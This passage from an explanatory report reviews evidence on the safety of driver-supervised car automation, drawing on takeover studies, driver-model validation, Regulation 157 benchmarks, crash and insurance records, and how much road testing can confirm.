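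The more the two steering forces opposed each other, the less the drivers felt that the car understood their intentions. Some also said that the car's resistance made them feel less in control. George and colleagues consider these findings preliminary, since their volunteers were all students and researchers aged 23 to 36, and had no pedals to brake with. But the experiment suggests that automation can interfere with an attentive driver's actions, which the lorry example and the attention models don't account for.

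### Takeovers in real traffic

Simulated and real takeovers can differ substantially. Liang and colleagues compared the mean response time of 2.72 seconds in published studies with an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' drivers were probably trained testers who expected to intervene, so the difference doesn't show that ordinary drivers respond faster on the road.

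*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents a much larger collection of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. The recordings come from openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add to their cars. In about two-thirds of the clips, openpilot only recorded while the car's factory system drove. Wang and Zhou examined 6,206 takeovers in detail, excluding those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

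In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the automation switched off, typically by less than a tenth of a second. Many of these drivers received no takeover request, so their takeover times can't be measured from one.

The danger often grew briefly after the driver took over. Time to collision, the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed, is how long the two cars would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision in the next five seconds was below the lowest in the previous five. Among the takeovers that involved braking, average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

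Time to collision can keep falling after a takeover even when the driver is braking hard enough to avoid a crash. With a closing speed *c* and a gap *s*, steady braking at *c*²/(2*s*) is enough to avoid hitting a car moving at constant speed, but time to collision starts to rise only when braking exceeds twice that, *c*²/*s*. Across all takeovers with a valid measurement, the median of the lowest times to collision after the switch was a comfortable 8.7 seconds, but some cases were much closer. Wang and Zhou separately reviewed 749 critical events and found 323 in which the car was rapidly closing on another. In 40% of those, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover.

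Drivers braked harder when they were closing faster or had less time left. The researchers fitted this formula to 822 takeovers:

braking = 3.21 × *v*<sup>0.74</sup> × *s*<sup>−0.22</sup> × (*c*/*s*)

where *v* is the driver's own speed, and all quantities are in metres and seconds. (The full version also has a delay of about a third of a second, part of which comes from the car.) When they tested the formula on drivers whose data they had held back, and supplied the actual motion of the car in front, it predicted the gap over five seconds with a typical error of 1.34 metres.

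The formula can be used to check the crash probability of 0.489 that Eiras and colleagues computed for an unassisted driver. For that driver's speed, gap and closing speed, the formula gives braking of 2.9 m/s², almost three times the 1 m/s² needed to avoid a crash. Drivers who have noticed the car in front should therefore hardly ever hit it. The crash probability would be near one half only if about half of all drivers were not looking at the road.

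The recordings can't show how many drivers fail to look. The collection contains only takeovers, so it omits drivers who should have intervened but didn't. The published clips show the road but not the driver. People who install a recording device in their own car may also be more interested in the car's automation than the average owner.

### What drivers learn in a month

Studies that follow the same drivers for weeks can show whether their attention changes. In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, describes two month-long studies it worked on with MIT's AgeLab.

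In the first study, 29 people drove a Volvo S90 with a partial automation system called Pilot Assist. They ate, groomed themselves or used a phone or other device more often with the system on than with it off. Volvo updated the software twice during the project, which split the drivers into three groups. The first two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group's distraction was very high and about the same in both halves. Its drivers were doing something else for more than 30% of the time the system was on.

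Some of the difference between driving with and without the system may be due to driving conditions. Drivers choose when to switch automation on, and if they do so in light traffic, they may have looked at their phones more then even without it. The increase over the month is harder to explain this way. The third group also consisted of people who often drove on highways, so its high level of distraction can't be attributed to the updated software.

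In the second study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot monitored attention by measuring the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it displayed a reminder, then gave a series of louder warnings, and finally stopped the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. In a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. About half of these came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

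Only 72 of the warnings escalated, and 16 ended in a lockout. One driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts. Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders rose 26% per mile while escalations fell 64%, so the share of reminders that escalated fell by about 71%. Drivers had learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel. They also looked away from the road, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often in the seconds around each reminder, so the drop in escalations does not show that they had become more attentive.

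The percentages are rough because they come from only 14 drivers, and IIHS says that the effect on safety is hard to measure. The reminders may have shortened the lapses, and short lapses are less dangerous than long ones. A driver model with fixed parameters can't represent this kind of learning. The table compares some of the formal models' assumptions with real drivers' behaviour.

| Assumption | Where it appears | What drivers did |
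|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the system never changes | Eiras and colleagues | Tesla drivers answered reminders about half a second sooner after the first week, but looked away more |
| Attention is lost at a constant rate | Calinescu and colleagues | Two groups of Volvo drivers became more distracted during the month |
| Reaction time has a known upper limit | Strauss and Mitsch | Average takeover times reached 19.8 seconds in some conditions |

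Calinescu and colleagues could partly account for this by re-estimating their rates using data from customers' cars, as they suggest. But they would need to observe where the drivers were looking, because a driver's response to an alert can be misleading.

In the lorry example, alerts lowered the crash probability from 1% to 0.4%, but the model left out how drivers might adapt to them. If the alerts kept working as well, but drivers came to rely on them and looked away with probability 0.20 in each second instead of 0.10, the equations would become *a* = 0.20 *d* and *d* = 0.80 *a* + 0.17 *d* + 0.03, which give *a* = 0.009. The crash probability would rise to 0.9%, cancelling five-sixths of the benefit.

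### A fitted model that drives off the road

Researchers can also test a driver model by running it through traffic that real people drove through. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021), Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink did this with a model that Sadigh and others had proposed for predicting how nearby drivers respond to an automated car. (It is unrelated to the steering clusters in Sadigh's 2014 paper.)

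The modelled driver always chooses the action with the highest score. The score is higher when the car keeps to a preferred speed, stays in a lane, stays on the road and avoids other cars. An algorithm infers how much weight a driver gives each of these by searching for weights that make the driver's recorded path likely.

Siebinga and colleagues found 5,581 single-lane changes to the left in highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and fitted a separate model to each. The fitting failed in 2,302 cases. They then ran each of the other 3,279 models in the situation it had been fitted to.

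| Outcome | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes, as the human had | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car in front | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

All the human drivers had changed lanes safely, but 41.7% of the models crashed or left the road. When cases in which fitting failed are included, the method reproduced the human's choice less than a quarter of the time. The test was also easy, because each model was tested in a familiar situation and was given the exact future paths of the surrounding vehicles. Even the models that did change lanes did so later than the humans, with less time to collision.

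One likely reason is that the modelled driver planned only 0.2 seconds ahead, which is about 6 metres at motorway speed. A different planning horizon or score might work better, so the result doesn't rule out other models of this type. It does show that a model fitted to human driving may not drive like a human.

Modellers often test a driver model by measuring the average distance between its path and the real driver's. But if the driver passes a lorry with half a metre to spare, a model whose path is off by 60 centimetres may hit the lorry and still score well. Siebinga and colleagues therefore check first whether the model made the same manoeuvre as the human, and only then how closely it matched the human's gaps and timing. Eiras and colleagues' model of highway driving has not passed either check.

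### The benchmark drivers in Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, which covers the approval of Level 3 lane-keeping systems, also uses driver models. It includes two as guides to which collisions a "competent and careful" human could have prevented. In *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Wang, Guo and colleagues take "careful" to mean noticing a risk in time, and "competent" to mean handling the car well in an emergency. A benchmark driver who notices risks too late would set too low a standard, while one who is too cautious could force automated cars to drive too timidly to be of much use.

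The first model comes from Japanese experts, who based its parameters on emergency-braking experiments with trained drivers. The simulated driver notices a car cutting in from the next lane when that car is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. After 1.15 seconds, the driver brakes at up to 7.6 m/s², but only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.

The second, the fuzzy safety model, predicts whether the two cars' paths will conflict and brakes in proportion to the risk. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² for a possible conflict and up to 6 m/s² if a collision is imminent. Neither model can steer around a hazard.

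The threshold model's fixed wait of 1.15 seconds is a weakness when the other car moves across quickly. A car 1.8 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide is still 0.475 metres from the lane marking when the benchmark driver notices it. If it drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s, it will be 0.1 metres over the line when the wait ends. At 2 m/s, it will be 1.8 metres over, so the whole car will already be in the benchmark driver's lane.

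In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested both models on 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, a US project that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in their daily driving. In each case, another car cut in and the volunteer braked just in time. The researchers reconstructed each scene without the volunteer's braking and let each model respond instead.

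| | Threshold model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked later than the human | 27 | 10 |
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference from the human | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashed | 3 | 0 |

With no response, 24 of the 38 cases would have ended in a crash, and the threshold model failed to prevent three of those. All three involved cars that moved sideways relatively fast, which fits the arithmetic above. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't represent a competent and careful driver, as it is supposed to.

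They find the fuzzy safety model overly careful. In five cases it braked more than two seconds before the human, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. A benchmark like this may classify a crash as preventable because the model had already slowed for a small movement that a good driver would reasonably have ignored.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the threshold model. Every event in the sample was a near-crash, so by definition all the human drivers had avoided crashing. The sample excluded drivers who crashed in similar situations, including any whom the model might have outperformed. The researchers also left out events in which the driver was distracted or steered away. The crash rate of three in 24 is also uncertain, and could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 32%. The timing results are stronger evidence, because they draw on nearly all the events, and because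 a benchmark for careful drivers shouldn't usually brake half a second later than volunteers who narrowly avoided crashing.

The two models differ even more when the car in front brakes. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) ran both models through thousands of situations from the highD recordings. The original drivers hadn't come close to crashing, so the researchers made the situations harder by starting the cars with gaps of 0.2 to 2 seconds between them.

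| Situation | Simulations | Threshold model crashed | Fuzzy safety model crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 3,620 | 538 | 387 |
| The car in front pulls out, revealing a slower one | 8,190 | 65 | 23 |
| The car in front brakes | 4,820 | 1,303 | 15 |

Both models are supposed to describe the same competent and careful driver, but in the last row the threshold model crashed 87 times as often as the other model. It doesn't account for the other car's braking, so it starts to brake too late. These counts aren't estimates of real crash rates, because people rarely drive only 0.2 seconds behind another car.

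The study mainly examined how the regulation describes traffic situations. The regulation reduces a cut-in to a few numbers, such as the speeds of the two cars and the sideways speed of the one cutting in, and assumes that these speeds stay constant. When the car in front brakes, the regulation describes its motion by its starting speed, final speed and average deceleration. De Gelder and Op den Camp ran each model on the recorded motion and then on the simplified version, and compared the failures.

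For braking cars, the simplified version missed many of the failures that occurred with the recorded motion. Suppose, for example, that a car slows from 30 to 18 m/s in four seconds, braking at 5 m/s² for the first two seconds and at 1 m/s² for the next two. If it braked steadily at the average of 3 m/s², it would cover 96 metres, but with the uneven braking it covers only 88. The driver behind therefore has 8 metres less room than in the simplified version, which can turn a near miss into a crash.

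Simplifying the recorded motion can also cause failures that the original motion didn't. If the other car changes lanes instantly, for example, the driver behind has less time to react than in reality. Adding an acceleration to the description of a cut-in improved the match, and descriptions that an algorithm condensed from the recorded motion generally did better still. No description was best for every model and every definition of failure. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require a justification for the description used.

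Both models represent someone who is already driving and paying attention. Even a perfect benchmark of this kind would therefore leave out the main problem with a supervised car, which is that a person may look up from a phone and have to work out why the car is signaling them to take over.

### What staged and recorded driving can establish

Simulators let researchers create dangers that would be unethical to stage on a road, and change one thing at a time. This makes them good for comparisons, such as between day and night driving, but they are much less reliable for absolute rates because volunteers know they are being tested and that a crash will hurt no one. That knowledge may make some more watchful than usual and others more careless, so researchers can't correct for it by adjusting the results in one direction.

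Recordings of real driving show what people do when a mistake could kill them, but they contain very few crashes. US drivers are in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles, so the expected number in the Tesla study's 12,000 miles is 0.04. Near-crashes are more common and can be used to check whether a driver model brakes at the right time. But a sample of only near-crashes leaves out the drivers who reacted too late to avoid a crash, and a crash probability has to measure how often that happens.

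Neither simulator studies nor road recordings come close to confirming that drivers catch 99.9% of the automation's errors. To show this with 95% confidence, researchers would need to see drivers catch about 3,000 independent errors without a miss. In a simulator, they would need about 3,000 volunteers if each can be surprised only once. On the road, if the automation errs once in 10,000 miles, they would need about 30 million miles of recordings and someone to check the video for every error the driver should have caught.

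## Crash and insurance records of cars with driver assistance

Crash records cover far more driving than any simulator study or set of recordings, and they contain real crashes instead of near misses. Researchers can use a car's identification number to find out whether it has partial automation (Level 2), but they can rarely tell whether the driver had switched it on. They can therefore compare cars with and without the system, and must then work out whether the system caused any difference in crashes.

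### Fewer crashes where the system is seldom on

*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), an IIHS study, compares the crash records of cars with and without partial automation. It covers Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, some with ProPILOT Assist, and BMWs and Minis from model years 2013 to 2017, some with Driving Assistant Plus. The crash data came from police reports in 17 US states between 2013 and 2022. Cicchino estimated mileage from odometer readings and the number of days the cars were insured.

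Cars with partial automation usually have other safety systems too, such as automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when a collision is imminent, and lane departure prevention, which steers a drifting car back into its lane. Comparing these cars with basic ones would overstate the benefit of partial automation, because the other systems also prevent crashes. Cicchino therefore compared Nissan Rogues that had ProPILOT Assist with Rogues that had only AEB (for rear-end crashes) or only lane departure prevention (for lane departures). She adjusted for the state, the model year, and the driver's age and gender.

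The main analysis covered limited-access roads, such as interstates, for which carmakers design these systems. Cicchino then repeated it on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use partial automation. Below 37 mph, ProPILOT Assist can centre the car in its lane only when the car is following another vehicle. The table shows how much lower the crash rate was for Rogues with ProPILOT Assist, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

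| Crash type | Limited-access roads | Roads up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Running into the car in front | 26% (0 to 45%) | 43% (20 to 59%) |
| Leaving the lane unintentionally | 25% (0 to 44%) | 31% (7 to 49%) |

The middle column shows about a quarter fewer of these crashes for cars with ProPILOT Assist, but something else about these cars or their owners probably explains much of the difference. If the system were responsible, the reduction should be largest where drivers use it and close to zero on residential streets, but it was at least as large on the slow roads.

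The 26% reduction is also suspiciously large. In a study of Volvo drivers that Cicchino cites, drivers had partial automation on for 8% to 20% of their miles on limited-access roads, depending on the version. If Nissan owners used theirs for 20% of those miles, and crashes were spread evenly over them, a system that prevented every rear-end crash while it was on would reduce the total by only 20%. Drivers who used GM's Super Cruise had it on for an average of 40% of the miles where it was available. At that level of use, ProPILOT Assist would have to prevent 65% of the rear-end crashes that AEB did not prevent while the system was on to produce a 26% reduction.

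Headlights may explain part of the difference. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have headlights that IIHS rated "acceptable" instead of "poor", and their advantage in lane departures on limited-access roads rose to 43% in the dark. But acceptable headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%, according to IIHS (2024). Better headlights should also matter less for rear-end crashes, because the car in front has tail lights. People who pay extra for partial automation may also be more careful drivers.

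The slow-road check is limited because the mileage data doesn't distinguish between types of road. If ProPILOT owners drove 35% of their miles on limited-access roads and the other owners drove 26%, the corrected reduction in rear-end crashes would be 45% instead of 26% on limited-access roads, and about 35% instead of 43% on slow ones. The larger reduction would then be on the roads where drivers use the system. Most of that reduction would still need another explanation, but the study can't rule out a modest benefit from ProPILOT Assist.

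Cicchino could study only lane departures for the BMWs, because the cars with partial automation also had a better version of AEB. On some models, the basic version worked only up to 35 mph, while the better one worked at any speed. BMWs with partial automation had 11% fewer lane departures on limited-access roads than those with lane departure prevention alone. The confidence interval runs from 32% fewer to 17% more, so the evidence for any effect is weak.

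These cars are now seven to 13 years old, and newer systems may work better. Some of the groups were also small. For example, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had only 69 lane-departure crashes on limited-access roads.

### Insurance claims

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an IIHS affiliate, had already studied insurance claims for the same Nissans and BMWs in 2021. Property damage liability claims, which cover damage to other people's property, are the most relevant to rear-end crashes. They were 8% less frequent for Rogues with AEB and forward collision warning than for Rogues without them, and the corresponding reduction for BMWs was 13%.

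For BMWs that also had adaptive cruise control, the reduction was 25%. Cicchino found that these cars also had the better version of AEB, so the additional benefit may not be due to cruise control. Partial automation brought no further significant reduction for either make.

HLDI's claims data comes from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the US, so it includes minor crashes that drivers don't report to the police. But it doesn't show the type of road or whether partial automation was on. Many claims are for low-speed collisions, which don't involve partial automation, so they would obscure any benefit it has on motorways.

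Newer evidence from other makes doesn't settle the question. Cicchino cites a 2022 study of GM cars on limited-access roads, which found no meaningful difference in crash risk between cars with and without Super Cruise. HLDI found that combinations of safety systems on Mazdas reduced insurance claims by up to 39%, according to CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance Claims* (2026). The average claim became more expensive, partly because sensors cost a lot to replace. The 39% reduction is for a bundle of features, so it can't be credited to partial automation.

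### Braking that doesn't depend on a supervisor

AEB is a useful contrast because it works whether or not the driver is paying attention, and most drivers leave it on. The largest study of it is *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a data-sharing project between carmakers and NHTSA. The nonprofit MITRE runs the project and published the study. MITRE matched nine carmakers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states, and identified 7.7 million vehicles that had been in a crash, 2.1 million of them in crashes relevant to the features studied.

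PARTS had no mileage data for these vehicles, so it used the number of times other cars hit them from behind as a substitute, a method called quasi-induced exposure. This assumes that how often a car is hit from behind depends on how much it drives in traffic, not on whether it has AEB.

| | Hit the car in front | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
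| Without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

The ratio is 58% lower for cars with AEB. After adjusting for differences in drivers, roads and vehicles, PARTS estimates that AEB reduces these crashes by 49% (95% confidence interval 48% to 50%). The reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023.

The narrow interval covers only sampling error. If, for example, other drivers hit cars with AEB 5% more often because those cars brake more sharply, the true reduction is about 46%. That would still be a large effect, close to the 49% that Cicchino, using actual mileage, found for Nissan Rogues on limited-access roads.

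Other features had much smaller effects. AEB that detects pedestrians reduced crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 9%. Lane keeping assistance, which briefly steers a drifting car, reduced single-vehicle crashes in which the car left the road by 5%. Cars that also had lane centring, which steers continuously, had 4% fewer of these crashes than cars with no lane features.

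Lane centring and adaptive cruise control together make a car Level 2, so the 4% is some of the broadest evidence on newer partial automation. It suggests that continuous steering adds little benefit over occasional corrections. But PARTS, like Cicchino, recorded only whether a car had the feature. The figure also covers every type of road, so it could hide a benefit for drivers who often use lane centring on motorways.

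Automatic emergency braking was less effective in the dark, on wet roads and on bends, conditions that also trouble drivers. It also prevented fewer collisions with motorcycles and large trucks than with cars.

### When the car, the driver and the brakes all fail

The driver and the automation can fail at the same time, as they did in two fatal crashes in early 2024. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents, describes them in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). In each crash, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation, hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph at night. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact. Three people died in the two crashes.

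In San Antonio, the driver kept looking at the car's central screen. The attention monitor warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, but a brief glance at the road could reset its timer. In Philadelphia, the driver had been drinking, was speeding and was probably using her phone. The monitor couldn't detect whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it.

The NTSB concludes that the cars' automatic emergency braking probably couldn't have handled either situation, because the cars ahead were stationary, the Fords were travelling at highway speed and it was dark. Multiplying separate failure rates for the automation, the driver and the brakes would therefore underestimate the chance of such a crash. The two crashes show that the sequence in the lorry example can happen on a real road, but they are too few to establish a crash rate.

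The NTSB recommended better driver monitoring, federal performance standards and mandatory recording of crash data, but it can't enforce its recommendations. NHTSA, which has enforcement power, was investigating BlueCruise in April 2026, according to the news site ArcaMax. It was also investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a partial automation system despite its name, performs in poor visibility.

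### Crash reports without mileage

Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes in which partial automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 such crashes and Ford 35, according to the NTSB. Tesla's reports made up about 85% of the total.

This doesn't show that Teslas are 70 times as dangerous as Fords, because a carmaker that collects little data will report few crashes, however many its cars have. Tesla learned of 83% of its crashes from data its cars transmitted. Ford's cars don't transmit whether an airbag has gone off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the NTSB contacted it.

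The reports can't be used to calculate a crash rate, even for Tesla, because carmakers don't have to report how many cars they have sold or how many miles those cars have driven. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the data may not represent all crashes.

NHTSA changed its crash reporting rules in June 2025. For partial automation, the rules now cover crashes that involve a death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian or another person outside a vehicle. They don't cover crashes whose only serious consequence was that a vehicle needed towing, although the NTSB still lists these. A fall in reports after the change could therefore reflect the new rules rather than safer cars.

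### One major collision in 5.1 million miles

Tesla reports about 5.1 million miles per major collision with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on, compared with a US average of about 0.7 million, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). To attribute this roughly sevenfold difference to the system, Tesla would have to show that the two figures cover similar crashes, roads, cars and drivers.

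The US figure seems to cover fairly serious crashes. It must leave out many minor ones, because US drivers are in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles, more than twice as often as the figure implies. For a fair comparison, Tesla's count would need to include every crash above the same severity threshold. If its definition left out half of them, the true distance between crashes would be about 2.5 million miles instead of 5.1 million.

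Interstates accounted for 26% of US miles in 2021 but only 10% of crashes, according to Cicchino. Even without automation, a car driven only on interstates would go about 2.6 times as far between crashes as the average car. Cicchino cites a study by Noah Goodall that adjusted Tesla's earlier Autopilot figures for motorway driving and found that crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported.

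Tesla's figures for non-highway driving alone also show longer distances between collisions with Full Self-Driving than for Teslas driven manually, so motorway driving probably doesn't fully explain the newer figures.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* points out that the US average includes drunk drivers and many older cars with no safety technology. Even if road type accounted for the full factor of 2.6, these differences would still have to account for a further factor of about 2.8 to explain the gap without any benefit from the system. This is possible, but the published averages don't show whether it is true.

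Comparing Teslas with other Teslas removes the difference in cars, but drivers still choose when to use the system. Suppose a system has no effect on safety, and drivers switch it on for easy miles, with 0.2 crashes per million, and off for difficult ones, with 2 per million. The published figures would show ten times as many crashes per mile without the system. Drivers might also switch it off just before a crash, so the carmaker has to decide whether to count those crashes as happening with or without the system.

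A carmaker could avoid most of these problems by giving a new system to a random half of its customers and comparing all crashes in both groups, whether or not the system was on. This would also capture changes in drivers' behavior, such as paying less attention after months of smooth driving.

### Why driverless results don't carry over

Driverless cars are easier to evaluate because the automation is always driving and the operator logs every mile. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 with that of human drivers in the same urban areas and years. They excluded motorways, which the driverless cars didn't use.

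Waymo had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, whereas people often don't report minor crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each Waymo crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They kept 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

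The result depends on these judgements. Across all the companies in the data, 16% of the crashes that the researchers considered too minor to count had some police involvement. If the same share of the 308 Waymo crashes they left out should have been counted, Waymo's rate would be about 2.3 crashes per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

Teoh and colleagues found a larger reduction of 81% for crashes in which someone was injured or killed. This is partly because driverless cars can be empty, and nearly half of the Waymo cars in their 64 crashes had nobody inside.

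Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify crash descriptions from every driverless operator that reports to NHTSA, and compared the mix of crash types with that in a national sample of police-reported crashes. This comparison does not require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path each made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind, while the two numbers are equal for human drivers.

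These proportions can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall, but they are consistent with the lower crash rates in other studies. Jang cites a study by Kusano and colleagues (2024) of 7.1 million driverless miles by Waymo, which found an 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury than for human drivers. Jang's results also give reason for caution about any study that relies on the operators' descriptions. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model classified only seven of them that way from the descriptions. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end comparison.

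Even a perfect study of driverless cars such as Waymo's couldn't measure how often a driver catches the automation's errors, because those cars have no driver. Yet this rate matters most for the safety of a supervised car. If the automation makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles, as in the earlier supervision arithmetic, a car whose driver catches 99% of errors would crash slightly less often than Waymo's cars, while one whose driver catches 90% would crash about eight times as often as Waymo's.

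The cars and the roads differ too. Waymo chooses where its cars operate, and nearly half of the crashes in Teoh and colleagues' sample were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less. Privately owned cars with partial automation do much of their driving with the system on at motorway speeds, and they often have different sensors and less capable software.

### The modelled halving and the crash record

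Eiras and colleagues calculated that their assistance system would reduce the probability of a crash in one highway scenario by 51%, which is close to the 49% reduction that PARTS found for AEB. The similarity is a coincidence, because AEB brakes hard on its own in an emergency, while the modelled system mostly gives advice and makes small corrections to a person's driving. The AEB result therefore can't confirm the model's assumptions about how drivers respond to suggestions.

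Nissan's and BMW's partial automation is a closer match because it also shares the driving with a person, although it steers and controls speed continuously. There is no convincing evidence that it prevents more crashes than automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention already do. This doesn't refute the modelled result either, because a real halving of crashes in a narrow set of situations could barely show in the overall crash record.

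Cicchino calculates that only 6% of US police-reported crashes in 2021 were rear-end collisions or unintentional lane departures on interstates. If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate miles, and it prevented half of these crashes while it was on, total crashes would fall by 1.5%. Few of the studies above could reliably detect such a small change. The studies could detect a large reduction in the relevant crashes, but only with data on when the system was on.

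None of these crash studies tests a formal guarantee, and none of the driver-model studies described earlier compares its computed probability with the crash record of a car on sale. Eiras and colleagues' system exists only in a model, so it has no crash record. To test such a guarantee, a carmaker would have to publish the predicted crash probability for a defined scenario before selling the car, then count how often its customers' cars entered that scenario and how often they crashed in it.

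PARTS compared how well different models' automatic emergency braking performed in NHTSA's track tests with how many real crashes it prevented. Cars that failed the tests also prevented fewer rear-end crashes on the road, so the tests helped predict real performance. This is a much simpler kind of prediction than one about driver-supervised automation, because a car's braking for a test target can be measured without modeling its driver.

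## How much road testing can confirm, and what a proof can add

Road testing can in principle settle what driver models and simulators can't, because every mile involves a real car on a real road. Suppose a car has the same probability *p* of a given kind of crash in every mile, and that one mile doesn't affect the next. It then completes *n* miles without such a crash with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Once this falls to 5%, a clean record would be surprising for a car with a crash rate of *p* or worse, so the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is lower. Solving for the distance gives the zero-failure rule:

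*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The 300 crash-free trials that bounded the lorry example's crash probability at 1% follow the same rule.

The formula is standard in reliability testing. Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied it to automated cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, to get their figure of 275 million miles. The table shows their results for 95% confidence. The last column also requires an 80% chance that the test succeeds if the car really is 20% safer than human drivers.

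| Event | US rate in 2013, per 100 million miles | Miles without the event to show a lower rate | Miles to show that a car is 20% safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The 2024 rate of 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles gives 272 million miles, almost the same as the 275 million in the first row. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

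Even a car that is safer than human drivers will often fail a zero-failure test. A car with half the human death rate has a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. When deaths occur, the distances in the last column are more realistic.

Kalra and Paddock calculated these distances for cars that drive themselves everywhere, and noted that other kinds of automation need different benchmarks. A system that works only on US interstates, where crashes are about 2.6 times rarer per mile, would need about 4.1 million crash-free miles instead of 1.6 million.

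Carmakers can sell supervised cars in large numbers, which is an advantage in collecting miles. A million cars that each cover 12,000 miles a year drive 275 million miles in just over eight days, or in six weeks if their owners use the automation for a fifth of their miles. The shortage of miles is therefore mainly a problem before the car goes on sale, when trained test drivers usually do the supervising. Their record doesn't show how often customers will crash.

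### Starting from prior confidence

The zero-failure rule leaves out everything a carmaker knew before road testing, including any proof. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge by starting with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible crash rate, and updating it with the test results. But no one can honestly state a probability for every possible rate, and when crashes are rare, the answer depends heavily on the details of the prior.

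Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor states a few beliefs, and the method finds the least favourable prior that fits them. Engineers had used it for systems such as nuclear protection software, where testers expect no failures at all. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, extended it to cars, which do sometimes crash. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed it further. Their main theorem uses these inputs:

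| Input | Meaning | Value in their example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | The death rate per mile that the assessor wants to rule out | 1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, the human rate |
| ε | The engineering goal, a much lower rate | 1.09 × 10<sup>−10</sup> |
| θ | Confidence, before road testing, that the car meets the goal | 0.9 or 0.1 |
| *p<sub>l</sub>* | The lowest rate that is possible at all, since tyres can burst | 10<sup>−15</sup> |
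| *n*, *k* | Miles driven and deaths observed | |

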